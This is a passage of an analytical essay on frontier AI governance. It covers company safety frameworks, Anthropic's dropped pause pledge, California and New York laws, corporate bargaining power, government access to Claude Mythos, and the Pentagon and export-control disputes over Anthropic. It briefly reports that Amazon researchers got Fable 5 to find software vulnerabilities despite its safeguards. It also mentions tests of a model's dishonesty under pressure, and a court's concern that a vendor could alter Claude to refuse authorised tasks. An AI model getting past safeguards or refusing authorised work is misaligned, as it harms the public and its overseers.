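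A small group of organisations and people spread safety frameworks between companies. METR compares companies' policies element by element, so latecomers can see what earlier ones contain. Google DeepMind cites these comparisons, as well as technical reports by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023. Staff also moved between organisations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. Holden Karnofsky promoted if-then commitments from outside the companies before he joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. Staff movement does not by itself explain why OpenAI adopted a framework, because the best-known moves were from OpenAI to Anthropic, while the framework spread from Anthropic to OpenAI.

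OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first two companies to follow, probably adopted their safety frameworks because of a peer's example and some official encouragement. Most of the others probably adopted theirs because of the Seoul deadline. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since they might have written similar policies anyway once their models began to worry them.

### Shared headings, different thresholds

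The frameworks are most alike in the topics they cover. According to METR, all twelve cover accountability, future updates and safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the protection of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven address whether tests bring out everything a model can do.

METR is generous in what it counts as an element. Among the conditions for halting deployment, it includes an OpenAI clause that gives the company's leadership the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It also includes xAI's requirements that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. The number of elements that frameworks share is therefore a much better measure of their similarity in form than in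 substance.

Biological weapons are the best subject to compare closely, because almost every framework covers them. The table gives the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, the corresponding threshold from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's threshold as METR quotes it from the September 2025 version of that company's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
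|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| What the help achieves | They can make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and use them | They can create known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in set scenarios |

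All three companies worry about a similar person, someone without rare expertise or a state's resources, but their thresholds differ. A model that helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen, but not spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires help with using the weapon. Whether it crosses Google DeepMind's depends on an estimate of how much harm would follow, including how many people would try.

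The companies also measure added risk against different baselines. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare their models with a world that had no capable chatbots, so a rival's release does not make their own models look safer. Amazon asks whether its model gives more help than other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include other companies' chatbots, Amazon's threshold will become harder to reach as those chatbots improve, even if its own model is no less dangerous.

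The companies have thus converged on which dangers to test for and roughly whom to worry about, but not on a common measure.

### Allowances for rivals

The three leading developers have also weakened their frameworks in a similar way, by making some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic had such a clause from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version, of October 2024, was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate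 the risk.

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the clause, OpenAI would announce the change, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, but standards can still fall a long way if every developer needs to be only slightly stricter than the least careful one.

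Google DeepMind considers rivals when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if each of five developers points to the other four, none of them counts the risk they create together.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third safety level must withstand. It argued that the weapons risk at that level came from many users getting around the safeguards rather than employees stealing the model.

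### Anthropic drops its pledge

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding measures, such as security against theft by most state-backed hackers, are now among the recommendations.

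Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also gave three practical reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high.
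- Governments had done less than it had hoped, and US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness.
- No company could meet the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

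Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It will still delay a highly capable model in two cases: if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither case covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back most.

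The critics mainly object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk but defends the release will get less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. If the problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, because they had never thought a pause likely, the earlier escape clause had already made the pledge conditional, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

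That defence is persuasive about Anthropic's candour but does not address the objection about outside control. Anthropic still sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. An amendment in April gave some of this power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance structure. The Trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewer.

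Anthropic has also kept revising its thresholds. Version 3.0 set the higher biological threshold at significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since a revision in May, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace the rare experts such a project would otherwise need, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The company maintains that this describes the danger better, and it may be right. But the first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so an outsider cannot readily tell whether Anthropic has become stricter.

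### From company policy to state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made safety frameworks mandatory for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. METR had found largely the same topics in companies' voluntary policies.

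California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But California lets each developer decide at what capability a model becomes dangerous and which safeguards are enough. The developer therefore writes the standard, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

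The law has led companies to write compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic has one, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May 2026 for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework. Both are on the EU code's list of risks that signatories must assess, so public rules have begun to change what the companies write. But because the documents are separate, a promise made only in a voluntary policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. This probably applies to Anthropic's old pause pledge, unless its compliance framework repeated it.

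An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a company words its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and its framework lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act alone over long periods. The framework partly supports each side, because it lists the safeguards without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk. California is not known to have imposed a penalty.

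New York's legislature originally wanted the state to set its own standard. The RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow their own frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow the same model of holding companies to frameworks they write themselves.

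Such laws make a company's promises more credible, but they also give its lawyers a reason to keep those promises few and vague, because the company could be found in breach of any specific commitment it makes. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge less than two months after California's law took effect. Nothing in its explanation suggests that the law was the reason, and it had already moved its legal duties into a separate document. However, a developer writing its first framework today knows that a state attorney general may cite it in court.

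## Whether companies can make governments yield

Legislators may drop a duty from an AI law because companies lobbied against it. They may also drop it before any company complains, because they fear losing investment or access to a product. Political scientists call this second kind of influence structural power. It comes from a company's place in the economy or the supply chain.

### Influence without asking

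Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why governments court investors without being asked. In a market economy, companies decide where to build, whom to hire and which technologies to develop. A government can forbid a factory but can't order a company to build one, so it has to offer inducements. Officials want the jobs and growth because voters blame them for recessions. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books agreed with Lindblom that it is a mistake to treat business as just another interest group, like unions or churches. Lindblom later used the term "punishing recoil" for the fall in investment and employment that follows when a government burdens companies, even if no company meant to punish anyone.

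India is a possible example of this with AI. In late 2025 Google pledged to invest $15 billion there, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, although Amazon's figure covered all its Indian businesses. In February 2026 the government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. If ministers offered it to attract more such pledges, they behaved as Lindblom would expect. But companies large enough to attract such offers usually lobby too, so outsiders can rarely tell how much governments were influenced by lobbying and how much by the hope of investment.

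The political scientist David Vogel objected that business often loses political disputes, which is hard to explain if its power is structural, or built into the economy. Later scholars answered that structural power varies between periods, countries and individual firms, and that governments and companies depend on each other.

Susan Strange used the term more broadly in *States and Markets* (1988). For her, structural power was the ability to shape the conditions under which others have to act, and it came from four structures:

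- Security concerns who protects people, and from what. AI developers have begun to matter here, because a model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers.
- Production concerns what people make, and how. Developers are changing how other companies work but depend on Nvidia and TSMC for their chips.
- Finance concerns who can create and allocate credit. Developers are weak here, since they need other people's money to build.
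- Knowledge concerns who makes discoveries and who may use them. This is the developers' strongest position.

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes the "platform power" that companies such as Amazon and Google get from their direct link to the millions of people who use their services every day. Politicians hesitate to regulate these companies because they expect those users to be angry. Neither lobbying nor the threat of disinvestment explains this power. Nobody thinks Google would stop investing in its search engine if it lost a political fight, so politicians fear losing votes more than jobs. Platform power weakens when a scandal turns users against the company, or when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers, as happened to Facebook over elections and privacy.

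Chatbots have many users, but switching chatbots is easier than leaving a social network. An early test came in March 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini called the order excessive, the kind of reaction Culpepper and Thelen would expect. The authority nevertheless kept the order in place for about four weeks, until OpenAI improved its privacy notices and added an age check.

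### A bargain in numbers

In a simple bargaining model, the side with the better alternative to a deal gets more from it. Say a state and an AI company can make a deal worth 100 in total. Without it, the state's best alternative is worth 10 and the company's is worth 40, so the deal creates a gain of 50. If they split that gain equally, the state gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the company gets 40 + 25 = 65, without the company having to make any threat.

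In general, the state receives half of (100 + its own fallback − the company's fallback). It can increase this amount by improving its own fallback or worsening the company's.

| Situation | State's fallback | Company's fallback | State gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| The state finds another supplier | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Other states set the same terms, so the company has fewer places to go | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
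| Both of these changes | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| The company has already built a data centre it cannot move | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The numbers are invented, and real bargainers may not split the gain equally. The model also helps to judge threats. A company with a fallback worth 40 would lose by walking away from an offer of 45, so its threat to leave would be a bluff. But governments seldom know a company's fallback, and the company has a reason to exaggerate it. Lobbying adds to structural power here by changing what officials believe about the alternatives.

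### Threats to leave

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known threat in May 2023. A month earlier, members of the European Parliament had added rules for developers of large models to the draft AI Act (SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023)). Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. The Decoder (2023) reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a member who had worked on the law, refused to be "blackmailed". Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In The Decoder's view, OpenAI would never have given up a market of more than 500 million people to Google.

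The final Act kept binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, so Altman's threat did not achieve its main aim. The duties were milder than some members of the parliament had wanted, but the threat is unlikely to be the reason. In November 2023, six months after Altman withdrew it, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. France and Germany had start-ups of their own to protect.

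A company can achieve more by carrying out its threat. In 2021 Google and Facebook fought an Australian law that would make them pay publishers for news. Google used its own services to lobby Australians against it, as Good Authority reported, and threatened to withdraw its search engine. Facebook blocked news in Australia. Within a week the government had agreed to amend the law, and Facebook restored the news. One amendment required the minister to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. The speed of the change and the public negotiations make it very likely that Facebook's block caused the amendments. Parliament still passed the law, and both companies paid publishers.

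Companies have withheld AI products from Europe, with less success. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to work with competitors' products. The European Commission did not relax the law, and in March 2025 it ordered Apple to open its system further to other companies' devices. Apple released the features in Europe within weeks. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025, and that May the regulator let the training go ahead after Meta had made it easier for people to object. Both sides gave something up. Meta's delay may have hurried the regulator, but the changes Meta made would be enough to explain the approval.

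Meta also withheld some of its open-weight models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Meta lost little by doing so, because it gave those models away, and it is not known to have won any change in the law. A delay can also reflect real legal uncertainty or unfinished engineering rather than a threat.

Companies have sometimes given way to governments over data centres. In March 2022, Meta paused a very large project in Zeewolde, in the Netherlands, after the Dutch Senate asked the government not to sell it the land, and it abandoned the project that summer. Near Santiago, Google dropped its original design in 2024 after a Chilean court had partly reversed its permit, and said it would start again with a system that used less water. Neither company is known to have won a concession by stopping work. However, these cases show public authorities refusing a project, while Lindblom's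 theory is mainly about authorities that never dare to refuse. A list of failed threats will tend to understate structural power, because companies don't need to threaten a government that gives way in advance.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Governments are less able to refuse a company's terms when they need its model for their own security. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It offered the model for defensive work to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that about 150 more organisations in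 over 15 countries were joining, and that each had to meet the company's security requirements first.

The first group had no Indian members, as Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported. European authorities knew almost nothing about the model while Britain was already testing it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The table shows how several governments responded.

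| Government | How it sought access | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Its AI Security Institute tested the model before the rollout | The original model, but not Mythos 5.1 in September |
| Japan | It asked for access, which the US Treasury secretary promised in May | Access for the government and some banks from June |
| European Union | Commission officials negotiated with Anthropic in San Francisco | An offer in late May, a refusal in June, and Mythos 5 by September, but not 5.1 |
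| India | It negotiated with Washington, Anthropic and companies testing the model from April | Access for its computer emergency team, CERT-In, by early November |

Japan's finance minister said her country was "very grateful", according to *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the American promise during a visit to Tokyo. The Japanese government therefore dealt with Washington as well as the company.

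The EU's negotiations were harder. One open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used Mythos (Dubois and Murgia (2026), *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). After the US issued an export-control order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, Anthropic told ENISA that it would get no access. Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to the Mythos preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* argues that the order left Anthropic to decide case by case which existing partners could keep using the model, and that the company hadn't published its criteria.

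The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, but foreign institutions' access remained uncertain. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the first offer (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

Reports conflict on when Indian agencies got access to Claude Mythos. Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* said in early June that they already had it, but officials were still negotiating in July. The US order may have interrupted an arrangement that was almost complete. In late June, India asked Washington for protection against sudden cut-offs (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026)). When CERT-In got the model, it ran only small experiments to avoid exposing sensitive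 data on servers it did not control (The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*).

A model like this can worsen a government's fallback merely by existing. In April, India's finance minister told banks to prepare for attacks using Mythos, long before her government could use it for defence. In Strange's terms, Anthropic had changed the security structure for countries that weren't its customers. That change might have come soon anyway, since Anthropic expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

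None of these governments is known to have changed a law or dropped an investigation in return for access. The European Commission sent leading developers its first formal requests for information about two weeks before it confirmed that ENISA had the model, and it questioned Anthropic again in November. The episode is good evidence that these governments were dependent, but weak evidence that Anthropic used their dependence to influence them. They depended in large part on the US government, which could overrule Anthropic's offer of access.

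American agencies depend on the companies too, but they have more suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. By 1 May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Civilian use is also growing. On 1 December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government. Some participants in the earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, but Anthropic has not said how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed (unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026)).

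### Better fallbacks

A company's bargaining power often falls after it invests. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, using mines and oil fields as his main examples. Before construction, a developer can choose among several countries. Afterwards, it cannot move its buildings and grid connections, and the host can raise taxes or tighten rules. Companies anticipate this and want guarantees in advance, such as a tax holiday that lasts until 2047. Unlike mines, AI data centres depend on chips that become outdated within a few years. A company keeps some bargaining power because it can put its next generation of chips elsewhere if it dislikes how the host treats it.

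Rival suppliers helped several governments. Japanese banks had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber about a week before they got Mythos (Japan Today, *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*). ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5 in September (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). During the American ban, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security launched models they presented as alternatives (Constantin, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, 2026). A second American supplier protects a government if Anthropic cuts off access, but not if Washington stops both companies from supplying it. Open-weight models offer better protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy a government already runs on its own machines.

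India's fallback was to use other models, which offered 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to an official cited in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Ten days earlier, Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported him as saying that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing. The earlier claim is easier to believe, because one can count completed tests but not fractions of a capability. Either way, the other models may miss the most important flaws, and an attacker needs only one flaw to succeed.

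Many governments also want sovereign AI, meaning models and computing power under their own control. The EU announced in 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for large AI computing centres, and India approved a national programme of about $1.25 billion in 2024. Other governments are buying domestic capacity from the developers themselves, for instance through OpenAI for Countries. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato makes the political case for such spending, arguing that Europe leads in digital regulation but relies on outsiders for the infrastructure it wants to govern.

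Sceptics doubt that the money buys much independence. A national data centre will probably still run on Nvidia's chips, which Washington can restrict. A domestic model that is a year behind may be fine for translating tax forms but inadequate for defending against attackers who use the best one available. In the bargaining example, raising the value of the state's fallback from 10 to 30 brought it only 10 more, so a programme that cost 15 would lose money on that deal. It could still be worthwhile if it improved many deals, or if the state needed insurance against a cut-off. For most countries, a tested open-weight model and enough computing power to run it would provide a good part of that insurance and be much cheaper than training a frontier model.

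### Joint market access

States can also bargain together. In a Project Syndicate commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers let AI developers into their combined markets only if the developers submit to testing before deployment and to independent audits. Candidates for the group include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and prepare a joint agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

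The proposal would weaken a company's ability to walk away. A developer can do without Brazil, but doing without Brazil, India, Japan and the EU at once would be much harder. LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents. A closer precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined.

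Holding the group together would be difficult. Each member would gain if the others enforced the conditions while it quietly accepted a new data centre or early access to a model. In the race for Mythos, for example, Tokyo, Brussels and New Delhi each negotiated separately. Members would also have to be willing to go without a model that failed the tests, which would be hardest if they needed it for their own defence. Washington might retaliate on behalf of its companies or restrict exports to the group.

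The EU would be the natural core of such a group, because the AI Act already sets conditions for selling there and the Commission can enforce them. Other members could begin by accepting European test results, which would save each the cost of building an institute and make it harder for a developer to play governments against each other.

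## Whether companies act for their home states

The Japanese government dealt with the US government as well as Anthropic to get access to Claude Mythos, and the EU lost its first offer of access after a US order. A government that relies on a foreign frontier AI developer therefore needs to know whom the developer will obey if the developer's home state objects.

### Principals and agents

Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney brought a model from economics into the study of world politics in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). A *principal* grants an *agent* conditional authority to act on its behalf, within limits, and can take that authority back. States delegate to bodies such as the International Monetary Fund partly because the staff know things that governments don't, but this knowledge also makes it easier for the staff to deviate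 from what governments want. Hawkins and colleagues call unwanted independent action *agency slack*. An agent may put in too little effort (shirking) or pursue its own aims (slippage). The principal can write tighter rules, pick agents who share its aims, monitor them, and cut the budgets of those that disappoint. Because these controls cost money, a sensible principal tolerates some slack.

By this definition, an AI company is not usually its home state's agent. The US government never asked OpenAI to build ChatGPT, and registering a company does not assign it a task. A defence contract makes a company the state's agent, but only for the contracted work. Outside such contracts, a company might be an *instrument*, which the state compels without delegating anything to it. It might be a *partner*, which cooperates in return for something and can leave. Or it might be an independent actor whose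 interests happen to match the state's.

When a company and its home state want the same thing, it is hard to tell whether the company is acting for the state or for itself. The political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran described a similar problem in 1983. If Congress rarely interferes with an agency, Congress may have lost control, or the agency may already be doing what Congress wants. The most useful cases are therefore those in which the company and the state disagreed.

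### Any lawful use

Claude was already running on classified US military systems when the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use of its models. The company insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Instead, on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only for foreign adversaries.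 Military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with the company.

The government argues that a private vendor should not dictate how the armed forces use a technology they have bought (summarised in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). Democratic accountability supports this argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. In November, the Pentagon's Emil Michael added a practical point, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms also forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which is what many defence contractors do (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His complaint covers more than the two exceptions over which the talks collapsed.

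Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond. An internal Pentagon memorandum cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level.

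On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. He wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after delivery. Nevertheless, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

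The majority treated Anthropic's restrictions as a risk of what Hawkins and colleagues call slippage, in which an agent deviates from its grant of authority. But an agent that states its limits before taking the job is negotiating what the grant will cover. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson took roughly this view in her dissent, which denied that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk Congress had in mind (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her distinction seems right for the two exceptions, but it is less reassuring to a commander who fears that the supplier will later interpret them more broadly than he does.

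The second ruling keeps Claude out of Defense Department work, including work by contractors, but not out of the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They point out that Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before making the formal determination, and warn that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing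 Bid*, 2026). No decision on it is known. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Parting was difficult for both sides. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed the figure, and the company still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were still planning in September to finish moving classified work to other models by October.

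### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June the government used a different power against the same company. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

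CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered a general shutdown. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, triggered the order by finding a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before release. If so, one part of the government overruled another within days.

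Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order, however, covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Japanese.

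A more basic doubt is whether a person who types a question into a chatbot receives an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that foreigners can train their own model on the answers of a better one, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the same regulations exempt compiled programs, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from them. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known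 to have ruled on the question.

The export lawyer Loveless gives the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and if officials believed foreigners could unlock a model's hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow flaw, new releases would halt across the industry. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

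The company later tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the single working exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The company ran these tests itself, but government specialists could have checked them within days. The order is therefore much easier to defend as a weekend precaution than as a ban lasting until July.

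The suspension interrupted work abroad and also drew political objections. President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle, and politicians from Gabriel Attal to Geert Wilders renewed calls for European AI (Shamir 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). The European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews). IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that some of this anger was misplaced, because the focus on nationality came from the statute and Americans lost the models as well. Americans and foreigners were both without the models for the first two weeks, but when Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American ones that defend critical infrastructure.

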